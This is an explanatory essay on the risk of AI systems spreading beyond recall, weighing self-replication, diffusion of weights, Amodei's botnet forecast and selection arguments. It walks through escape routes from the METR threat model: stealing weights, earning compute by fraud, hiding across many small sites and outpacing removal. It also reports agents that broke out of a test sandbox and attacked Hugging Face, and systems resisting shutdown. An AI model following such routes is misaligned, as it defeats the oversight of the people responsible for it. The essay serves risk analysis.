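# The uncontrolled spread of AI systems as a catastrophic risk, and what today's models show about it

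## What it means for AI systems to spread out of control

Some researchers count the uncontrolled spread of AI systems among the gravest risks from AI. They worry that a capable system could end up running in so many places, or held by so many people, that nobody could withdraw it. It might spread by copying itself from machine to machine, or people might spread it by downloading, stealing, selling and rebuilding it. These researchers mostly have in mind later systems, more capable than the chatbots the public first used in 2022 and 2023. Much of the dispute is about whether present systems provide any evidence for their concern.

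That dispute reached the general press in September 2026. For the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) asked experts whether AI agents could take over the internet. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just written that a swarm of agents might manage it within six to twelve months. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, described how this could happen. An AI system would get itself running on rented computers outside its developer's reach, so that "there's no one to turn you off", and then spread by breaking into more machines or finding money to pay for them.

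John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called this "completely unrealistic" because the best current models need massive data centres and few places could host them. Vishal Misra of Columbia University objected to the evidence behind the alarm. Agents had recently got out of a test environment at OpenAI, but Misra said they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security was "extremely lax".

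Thickstun partly agrees with Aguirre. He granted that things could get "really out of hand" if models could copy themselves onto other systems, since a model shut down in one place could reappear in another, but he denied that present models can do this.

### What there is to spread

An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it on text and other data by adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the function predicts well what should come next. Anyone with the weights, ordinary supporting software, and enough suitable chips can run the model, and an exact copy works as well as the original.

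A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model by switching off the service, because users only send requests and receive answers. The maker of an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, can take the file off its website but cannot withdraw the copies already on other people's machines.

A model by itself only turns input into output. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that such systems act "across many steps all on their own". Software runs the model's output as a command, feeds the result back in as new input, and repeats. This loop lets a model that produces text book a flight or rent a server.

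A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, with the conditions each step needs. Aguirre's sketch is in effect a small threat model with four conditions. The system needs a way onto the open internet. It needs to get its weights, or some other means of running, onto machines that its developer does not control. It needs money or stolen computing power to keep running. Finally, it has to escape notice or spread faster than people can remove it. The scenario fails if any one of these conditions is not met. Thickstun's objection concerns the supply of machines, and Misra's complaint about lax security concerns how the agents got onto the internet. Listing the conditions divides the disagreement into smaller questions, some of which people can test.

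A *catastrophic risk* threatens very large harm across society, while an *existential risk* threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The Black Death was a catastrophe that may have killed a third of Europe's people, but European societies recovered. AI systems that disabled power grids and banks for a month could also be catastrophic without being existential.

Nobody has a good method for estimating the probability of the existential case. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) collected guesses ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

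*Loss of control* lies between an ordinary accident and either of these outcomes. It is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only at extreme cost.

### Two routes to the same place

*Proliferation* is the spread of AI systems to so many places or holders that no one can recall them. It can happen in two ways, and treating them as one causes much confusion in public debate.

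*Diffusion* is the spread of AI systems through people, firms and states that obtain, copy or build them. It has already happened on a small scale. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files publicly, and Meta could not get them back. LLaMA was weak by later standards and the leak did no great damage, but a single upload by one person with access was enough to cause it.

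Aguirre's scenario depends on *self-replication*, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The system rents or seizes a computer, installs the copy and starts it, and the copy can then do the same. How fast the copies multiply depends on how quickly they find new machines compared with how quickly defenders clear them.

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes a similar distinction for computer crime, between people who use AI to hack and AI systems that hack on their own, "not even maliciously". He considers the second case stranger and potentially more destabilising. The distinction is useful, but diffusion and self-replication can combine. For example, a person could set up an open-weight model as an agent and instruct it to copy itself. Diffusion would have supplied the weights,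 and the agent could then spread by self-replication without any AI system having had to escape.

Policies divide along similar lines. *Nonproliferation* policies limit who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities by guarding model weights or restricting access to the chips that run them. *Resilience* policies prepare society to withstand misuse and failure, on the assumption that the capabilities will spread anyway.

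### What counts as going rogue

News reports in 2026 used the word "rogue" broadly. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) explained for the Associated Press that an agent goes rogue when it takes action beyond the task someone asked it to perform. An agent that deletes the wrong folder meets this definition. The term *rogue AI* can also refer more narrowly to an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation, whether or not it is conscious or malicious. A system that is rogue in the broad sense may be far from meeting the narrow definition if it is running inside a company that could stop it at any moment.

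The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, divides such activity more finely into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judges that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

Breaking *in* means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Criminals do this every day, and in 2026 AI agents did it too, most famously at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers British government tests in which models tried to trick people into adding malware to a software project. Sourbut says existing cyberattacks cost trillions of dollars a year, yet calls this largely manageable. Amodei feared that an AI *botnet*,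 a network of hijacked devices run together without their owners' knowledge, could cause billions of dollars in damage, which by comparison would only be a bad year for computer security. He was more worried about what a stronger system could do by the same means.

Breaking *out* means leaving the sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a system so that it cannot affect anything real. An agent can break in without breaking out if its testers have left it an internet connection. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face did both. A security researcher interviewed in Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said that in 2025, when the researcher's group was working on stronger sandboxes, some people still dismissed this possibility as science fiction.

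In a *full escape*, the system runs on machines that its developer does not control, so the developer can no longer stop it by shutting the model down. An agent that has only broken out usually still depends on a model running on the developer's servers, where the developer can cut it off. Proliferation by self-replication requires full escape to happen many times.

*Insider infiltration* does not require an AI system to escape. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An AI system becomes a possible insider when an organisation gives it passwords, payment rights or the power to change software, and it uses that access against the organisation's interests. An AI insider at an AI company or a cloud provider might be well placed to arrange a full escape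 later, because it would already be inside the defences.

### Where the idea came from

The fear that machines might take charge is about as old as the computer. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) traces it to a 1951 speech in which the British mathematician Alan Turing said thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and might "take control". Turing was concerned there with the machines' intelligence, and the idea that they might copy themselves has a separate origin.

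In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine like itself. The machine must contain a complete description of itself, but since the description is part of the machine, it seems to need a description of itself too, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one description twice. Let A be a device that builds whatever a description specifies, B a device that copies descriptions, and C a controller that runs A and then B. The combined machine A + B + C is given a tape describing A + B + C. A follows the tape as instructions and builds a new A + B + C. B then copies the tape without interpreting it, and C inserts the copy into the new machine, which can now do everything the original could. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in much the same way, both following its instructions and copying it.

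Computer programs can spread far more easily, since files are easy to copy and the machines to run them already exist. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that spread by itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris seems to have meant no damage. But the program's check against infecting the same machine repeatedly was badly designed, so copies piled up and the machines slowed to a standstill. By the usual estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those then online. Administrators worked out a remedy within days, sharing it as they went. The Morris worm showed that a self-copying program with no intelligence could escape its author's control within hours. It was also tiny and could run on a great many of the machines it reached. An advanced AI model can run on far fewer machines, which is the point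 Thickstun was making 38 years later.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about self-copying in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in his April 2000 magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Joy also made the argument from diffusion. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but he expected the new technologies to need little beyond knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups and even individuals.

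The first well-known attempt to test a language model for this ability involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities. The testers placed the model inside a simple program that could run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then examined whether that program could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down if it had a rented server, a little money and an account for using a language model.

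OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating autonomously, but noted that the experiments were preliminary and that the testers did not have the final version of the model and could not train it for the task. The test was also less dangerous than a real escape would be, because the program reached its model through an account. Such a program can copy itself many times, but whoever runs the service can stop every copy by closing the account. Closing an account would not stop a system running on copied weights. Later experiments with stronger models have gone further.

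### "Future systems" and "today's chatbots"

The distinction between existing AI systems and more powerful ones, which runs through the whole debate, hardened within days of GPT-4's release. On 22 March 2023, Aguirre's institute, the Future of Life Institute, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the pause to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer and more trustworthy. Nine days later, the institute responded to critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) and confirmed that people could keep using products already on the market.

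The signatories were also concerned about the chatbots of the day. They began their case with existing systems, which they said were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and called for ways to "track model leaks". In its answers to critics, the institute described discrimination and misinformation as deeply concerning harms of AI at any level of ability. It also cited a 2022 demonstration in which researchers got a model meant for finding drugs to propose biochemical weapons. The signatories saw present systems as part of a continuing rise in ability, and they most feared the more capable systems that would follow.

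The second famous text of that year, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, appeared on 30 May with hundreds of expert signatures. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention chatbots, describe the dangerous systems or give a date. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed both texts, was more specific in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He located the danger in systems that act in the world without a human checking whether their actions are acceptable. He also reported "profound disagreements" among AI scientists about the danger, with some regarding the whole subject as a distraction.

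Defenders and critics of the warning both appeal to the contrast between today's AI systems and the stronger ones it describes. Defenders say that the weakness of today's chatbots does not refute a claim about strong systems. They can therefore accept the finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Critics argue that if no existing system can do what the scenario requires, then no existing system gives any reason to believe in it, and an impressive conversation with a chatbot is no reason for fear.

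A little probability shows how far each argument reaches. Call the warning W and some observation about present models E. The odds on W after seeing E equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(E if W is true) / P(E if W is false).

In 2023, people who believed W and people who rejected it could both have expected GPT-4 to fail its replication test. The fraction was then close to one, so the failure changed the odds very little. This roughly supports the defenders' claim that such a failure doesn't refute W and the critics' claim that it doesn't support W. By the same rule, anyone who treats a breakout as evidence for W has to treat years without one as at least slight evidence against it, and a critic who relied on the absence of breakouts should change their mind somewhat when one occurs.

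How near dangerous AI systems are depends partly on how different they would have to be from today's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines the "powerful AI" he worries about as a model "likely similar to today's LLMs in form" (large language models, the kind behind chatbots) but smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. On that view, such systems would differ from today's in ability, and more progress of the current kind could produce them. If a dangerous system would instead need a different design, progress in chatbots is much weaker evidence of how near it is.

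Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so every leading model now in use belongs to the class whose training the signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted to halt. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, Amodei judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023. In *Going rogue*, Olle Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician who signed the letter, described the Hugging Face incident as the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels. A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* agreed that the models in that incident had shown serious capability by chaining together weaknesses across several systems, but said that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and that poor containment by humans is no evidence that an AI chose to escape.

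## The case that the danger is future systems that copy themselves beyond recall

People who fear self-replication make claims about both capability and intent, which need different evidence. Their case is easiest to examine as four premises, each assuming the ones before it.

1. Some future AI systems will be able to survive unaided, obtaining money, computing power and new machines without human help.
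2. At least one such system will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, or someone will release one deliberately.
3. Its copies will multiply faster than people can find and remove them.
4. The resulting population will have the means to do catastrophic harm.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 concern capability, though premise 3 depends on the defenders' capability as well as the system's. Only premise 2 concerns motive, and the motive may be a human one, because if someone releases a system on purpose, the system's own aims don't matter at that step.

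Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply a catastrophe. A population of copies able to do great harm might only earn money to pay for its servers. The argument also requires a second claim about motive, that the copies would use their power against people or that somebody would direct them to.

A chain of premises is also less probable than any single link. Someone who gives each premise an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of about 6%. At 90% each, the figure is about 66%. Premise 2 becomes easier to satisfy as capable systems become more numerous, because one failure is enough. If each of n systems has an independent chance q of getting loose, the chance that at least one does so is

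1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a hundred AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of copying themselves beyond recall, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. Real systems are not independent, since developers train them in similar ways and they may share the same flaws, so the true figure could be much lower. But the risk can still grow with the number of systems, which is why people worried about self-replication also care how many companies and individuals hold capable models.

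### How a population could establish itself

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. In November 2024 it published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which works through premises 1 and 3 in more practical detail than most writing on the subject. It describes what sufficiently capable agents might do, not anything existing agents had done.

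The sequence begins when a developer loses control of a model. Thieves might steal the weights, the model might copy them out itself, or the developer might publish them, which makes this step trivial.

Next, the system has to acquire computing power, which costs money. METR's example of a possible source of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which they could spend on renting or buying processors. An AI agent has no legal identity, but METR doubted that sellers' identity checks would stop a competent one. It also pointed to the graphics processors that people buy for video games, which by its estimate made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

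By a rough calculation, an income of $200 million a year could support tens of thousands of agents working in parallel. If the agents spent all of it on data-centre processors at $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year each, they could keep about 11,400 processors running. If a capable model needs eight processors, that is enough for some 1,400 installations, each of which can handle many streams of text at once.

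The same prices limit growth. An installation of eight processors costs about $140,000 a year, and if it earns less than that, the others must make up the difference. Fraud also gets harder as more agents compete for the same victims, and banks would respond to a surge in losses. The estimate of hundreds of millions therefore depends on the agents being better than existing human criminals, or at least much cheaper.

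The population must then avoid being shut down. METR spoke to specialists and concluded that agents could probably keep most of their computing sites hidden if they spread the work over many small sites and competently used existing privacy tools. Anthony Aguirre described a simpler arrangement to Ortutay, in which the system runs on a cloud provider's machines. Either it would be "paying for your service", or the people paying would not know it was there. He suggested Bitcoin as one kind of money the system might obtain. A provider has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, and if someone else is unknowingly paying, the cost is hidden in their bill.

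Aguirre concluded that "they can't unplug you", but that is true only while the system goes undetected. A cloud provider that learns who its customer is can close the account in minutes, and regular payments leave a trail for investigators. Renting servers lets the system escape its developer but puts it within reach of another company. To last, a population of copies would have to use many providers or own its machines.

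Small differences between the speeds of copying and removal have large effects. Suppose every copy sets up one more each week. If defenders remove half of all copies each week, the population stays level. If they remove 40%, it grows by a fifth each week, and a single copy becomes about 13,000 within a year. If they remove 60%, it shrinks by a fifth each week and soon dies out. Real growth would slow as suitable machines ran short, but the example shows why people with slightly different estimates of how fast defenders can remove copies can reach opposite conclusions about premise 3.

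The last step in the threat model is damage, and it is the weakest. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that once a system can replicate reliably, monitoring its use and shutting down servers no longer work as safety measures. Their argument does not establish what a population of copies could do to the world.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but at the time it gave the threat lower priority than others. Judging by the numbers above, one good reason for that ranking is that defenders could run far more agents than the rogue population could. Eleven thousand processors would be a great many for a criminal gang, but the leading AI companies run hundreds of thousands. The defenders' agents would probably also be better, because the rogue systems would struggle to train successors while in hiding. A system inside an AI company that helps to build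 the next system would start with all the computing power that a rogue system has to steal or earn. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) places its research on autonomous capabilities in the same workstream as its research on the automation of AI development. METR was also preparing an assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk across the whole industry, so it had not dropped the underlying worry.

### Why a system would act against people

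METR's scenario assumes that something starts replication and keeps it going. Yoshua Bengio tried to explain what that might be. In May 2023 he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition is based on potential harm, so a system could meet it without ever leaving its developer's computers.

He started from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a human would soon surpass humans, because of the advantages of being digital. One advantage is that copies of a system can run on as many computers as it has access to and pool what they learn. If both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals. Such a system is potentially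 rogue if its goals do not properly include human well-being.

Bengio said only that such a system *could* be built, not that anyone would build one. He described several ways it might happen. In the simplest, someone builds it because they want to kill a great many people. Few people want that, and until now hardly any of them have had the means. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI and cheap enough hardware would give them the means, and it would take only one person to use them.

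A system might also become dangerous without anyone wanting it to. To reach the goal people have given it, it sets subgoals, some of which are useful for almost any goal. Grey and Segerie describe, for example, a system that manages a company's supply chain. It does the job better if it has spare suppliers, its own computing power and no interruptions, so it has some reason to resist being switched off at a busy moment, even if it has no desire for power. Bengio imagined a far stronger system following the same logic, which might turn most of the planet into one giant computer to complete a task and could destroy humanity in the process.

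He also worried about systems that discover how to control their own reward, since their main aim would then be to keep receiving it. He compared them to companies. Society tells a company to maximise profit within the law, as a rough stand-in for providing useful goods, and some companies respond by lobbying to change the law.

Bengio raised an objection to his own argument, that badly chosen goals may lead to harm but need not. He answered that nobody yet knew how to give a system suitable goals, and that a great difference in power would magnify even a slight mismatch. But if his hypotheses allow one superintelligent system with bad goals, they equally allow many with acceptable goals, in the hands of governments and companies that want to stop it. A rogue system would then cause a catastrophe only if it got well ahead of the others, or if attack were much easier than defence. Bengio's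 remarks about biological weapons and computer security give some reason to expect that attack will be much easier, since a virus may be easier to release than to contain, but his general argument about goals does not establish this.

Bengio's emphasis has changed since then. In 2023 he wrote that AI systems that people would lose control of did not yet exist, and that language models had little or no agency, though programmers were already turning them into agents. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said superhuman abilities might be a few years or decades away. By April 2025 he was focusing on how the agents themselves behave, and in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) he warned of self-preservation and deception in systems that pursue goals. He has since said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AIs "have goals that we did not put in", and compared training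 one to raising a tiger cub without knowing what kind of adult it will be.

His remedy developed from his view in 2023 that the safest AI would have no agency and would only understand the world. Two years later this had become a proposal for "Scientist AI", a system built to explain and predict without pursuing aims, which could also act as a monitor and guardrail for systems that do.

This change matters to premise 2. The simplest route described in 2023 required a murderous human, and experiments on chatbots could reveal little about how likely that was. The later account requires only that ordinary training produce unwanted goals. Researchers can look for such goals in existing models, and what they find can strengthen or weaken the account.

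### Survival of the hardest to remove

Another argument for premise 2 does not depend on AI systems having intentions. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will come to resist human control because those that resist will be the ones that remain. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

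He takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin three conditions that together produce evolution by natural selection, whether or not anything is alive:

- *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
- *Retention*: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems appear to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build different agents and customise them for different jobs. New versions inherit code, data and weights from old ones, and some versions get copied far more than others.

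Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He gives the example of two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. People will sooner or later switch off the first and keep the second. Likewise, an agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", and a company that uses the second may do better as long as nobody notices.

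Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄.

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which raises the average if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes between an individual and its successors, such as a developer training the trait away.

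Suppose that 1% of a population of escaped copies are hard to remove. In each round, every copy becomes two, then defenders remove half of the ordinary copies and a tenth of the resistant ones. An ordinary copy therefore leaves one successor on average, and a resistant copy leaves 1.8. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows 1.8-fold each round, so resistant copies are in the majority after eight rounds. Nobody has to design them to take over, because the defenders' removals select for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Grey and Segerie expect this kind of selection in a replicating population, where copies that hide better or earn more would replace the rest. They call the possible result a "point of no return".

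The example also shows that selection can make the surviving copies more resistant without ensuring that any survive in the long run. If defenders cleared 60% of even the resistant copies each round, and cleared ordinary copies faster, the resistant share would still rise while the whole population died out. Premise 3 therefore needs separate support.

Another difficulty is that computers copy files exactly. Bacteria mutate, but a million perfect copies of a model all have the same weights, so selection cannot act on the weights. Variation would have to come from different instructions, different stored memories, further training, or deliberate redesign. Hendrycks suggests that an agent would have reason to make varied successors, since a weakness shared by every clone could destroy them all. Bengio, who drew on Hendrycks's paper in discussing evolutionary pressure, points to the thousands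 or millions of people who tinker with AI code and prompts. Both sources of variation are plausible, though the first assumes a system with considerable foresight.

The obvious objection to the whole argument is that developers control how AI systems reproduce. They decide which versions to train, sell and retire, and they can select for obedience. Farmers turned the aurochs, a large and dangerous wild ox, into the dairy cow by choosing which animals would breed. Developers control both terms of the Price equation, since they choose which models leave successors and can retrain a model before it leaves any.

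Hendrycks addresses this reply in an appendix. Developers can select only against behaviour they detect, so training may teach a capable system to hide a trait instead of removing it. A careful company that removes useful but selfish traits may lose business to a careless one. It may be too late to select at all once a system has been released, and even more so once people depend on it. He adds that a developer under competitive pressure chooses whatever keeps the company in business, so nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection.

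If every commercial choice counts as natural selection, then natural selection does govern AI, but it no longer follows that selfish systems win, because customers also pay for products that follow instructions. One of Hendrycks's own examples fits his argument poorly. Microsoft shipped its web browser, Internet Explorer, with its other software and stopped users from removing it, which should have helped it spread. People still moved to better browsers, and Internet Explorer died out.

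Hendrycks can answer that a browser does not scheme and that the fault that hurt it in the market was visible to everyone. His argument is strongest where faults are hard to see and competition is fierce, and he accepts that the intensity of selection is the open question. He says anyone who expects weak selection has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that there will be little competition.

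The reply about developers also loses its force once a population has escaped, because developers no longer choose which systems get copied. The selection argument therefore best supports the claim that escaped copies would become harder to control over time. It gives weaker support to the claim that a system will escape, and weaker still to the claim that the survivors would be violent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in which Hendrycks and his colleagues restate the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless. A definition this broad makes selfishness very likely, but also means that selfishness need not lead to catastrophe.

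Hendrycks doubts that a single system will break out of a laboratory and take control of the world almost overnight. He expects many AI agents to spread gradually and become more competent as they do. The head of an AI company described a much faster version of the danger in September 2026.

### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at "hundreds of billions of dollars", about a hundred times the "billions" that Ortutay reported, and expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. The essay came out in mid-September, so the 6–12 month period runs from about March to September 2027.

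Amodei's claim is conditional, and many of the people it alarmed overlooked the condition. He was speaking of a swarm as badly misaligned as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He did not predict that such a swarm would exist or attack. In terms of the four premises, he forecast the capability and took the motive from the July attack.

Amodei had two reasons for this forecast. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, with some sacrificing themselves to help the group succeed. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe.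 Sceptics could suspect him of alarmism, since he was arguing for slowing AI development, or of advertising, since he runs a company that sells AI, but neither suspicion bears on whether the forecast is right.

In 2024, a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights, made hospitals cancel operations and stopped banks from processing payments. Grey and Segerie put the damage at over $5 billion. Amodei's figure is equivalent to at least several dozen such failures. That is enormous, but an accident at one supplier caused at least a hundredth of that damage within days, without an attacker.

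In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) found security specialists divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, and expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. These views are compatible, since the CrowdStrike failure did worldwide damage through one supplier without coming close to controlling the internet.

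Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality. This is a fair criticism of the passage itself, because Amodei gave a cause for faster progress and an example of bad behaviour but did not explain how the swarm would seize so many machines, run on them and keep them. METR's threat model has gaps, but it does address those steps separately.

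Ordinary botnets already hijack machines by the million, and comparing them with self-copying AI helps show which steps are missing. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 recalls in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) that the malicious program Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. But most of those devices were cameras, video recorders and home routers, which can flood a website with traffic but cannot run a large AI model.

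In an AI botnet, models on a limited number of powerful computers would therefore probably direct a much larger number of weak, hijacked devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company behind a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off, and a swarm that uses an open-weight model still needs someone to pay for the computing power.

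Lee was thinking mainly of human attackers, who have to pay their bills. A self-sustaining system of the kind Aguirre described would pay its own bills or run on stolen computing power. Its need for powerful computers would then constrain it only if defenders could find the ones it uses among all the legitimate ones. So Amodei's forecast depends on premise 3 at least as much as on the speed of AI progress.

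It also depends on what "taking over" means operationally, which Dhamani told Sabin is the more useful question and which Amodei left open. Control of every connected device is unrealistic in the period Amodei named. A hidden presence on millions of devices, directed by models that nobody can locate and able to return after each clean-up, would be a much smaller achievement but would still count as "persistent".

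## The case that spread among people and firms is dangerous without any rogue AI

People could deliberately build the network Amodei feared, using AI systems that did exactly as they were told. Some researchers therefore think the spread of AI could lead to catastrophe even if every system obeyed its user. A dangerous ability might reach so many people that one of them uses it to kill on a vast scale. Or competition might push companies and governments to hand over so many decisions to AI that people end up with little say in their own future.

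### Many capable hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we were lucky nuclear weapons are hard to build. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the weapon. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because any bright student might rediscover it, and they could not confiscate all the glass and batteries. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

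Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

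A technology that does more harm per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom thinks most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

His examples come mainly from nuclear physics and biology. AI matters to the argument because it could let more people do such things. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and predicts that AI assistants could multiply that number by orders of magnitude.

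The earlier formula for at least one AI system getting loose also works for people. If n people hold a dangerous ability and each independently has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in ten million. With 30,000 holders, the risk is about 0.3% a year, or 3% over a decade. With three million holders, each no more dangerous than before, it is about 26% a year and 95% over a decade. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the risk proportional to the number of capable people, which is nearly right while the risk is small. Here, multiplying the number of holders by 100 multiplies the yearly risk by about 86.

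The value of p is made up, and nobody knows the real one. p depends on both the will to cause a catastrophe and the skill to succeed. Today's specialists have trained for years and work among colleagues who might notice odd behavior. Newcomers would face less of that scrutiny, which might raise p, but most would also be less skilled in a laboratory, which would lower it.

The assumption of independence also leaves out links between holders. A cult can recruit many of them, and one attack can inspire imitators. They also face the same obstacles, so a new vaccine would lower everyone's chances at once. Most importantly, their chances all depend on how hard the technology is to use, which is unknown. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is too hard for anyone, making p zero, and a 10% chance that p is one in a million. The average is still one in ten million, but with three million holders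 the risk over one year is now 9.5% instead of 26%. Over a decade it rises only to 10%, because if the technology is usable, disaster probably comes within the first few years. A 10% chance of devastation is still appalling, but it is far lower than the near certainty that independence implies over the same decade.

People can also release dangerous technology without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the hypothetical example of a research team that publishes a biological AI system to speed up medicine, though other teams think this too risky. The system becomes public if even one team publishes it, however cautious the others are. If ten teams could publish such a system and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

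Sceptics can point out that people who want to end the world have come nowhere near doing it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it had tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800, far below Bostrom's threshold. Making a weapon takes practical skill and organisation as well as instructions. AI assistants would also help the people developing vaccines.

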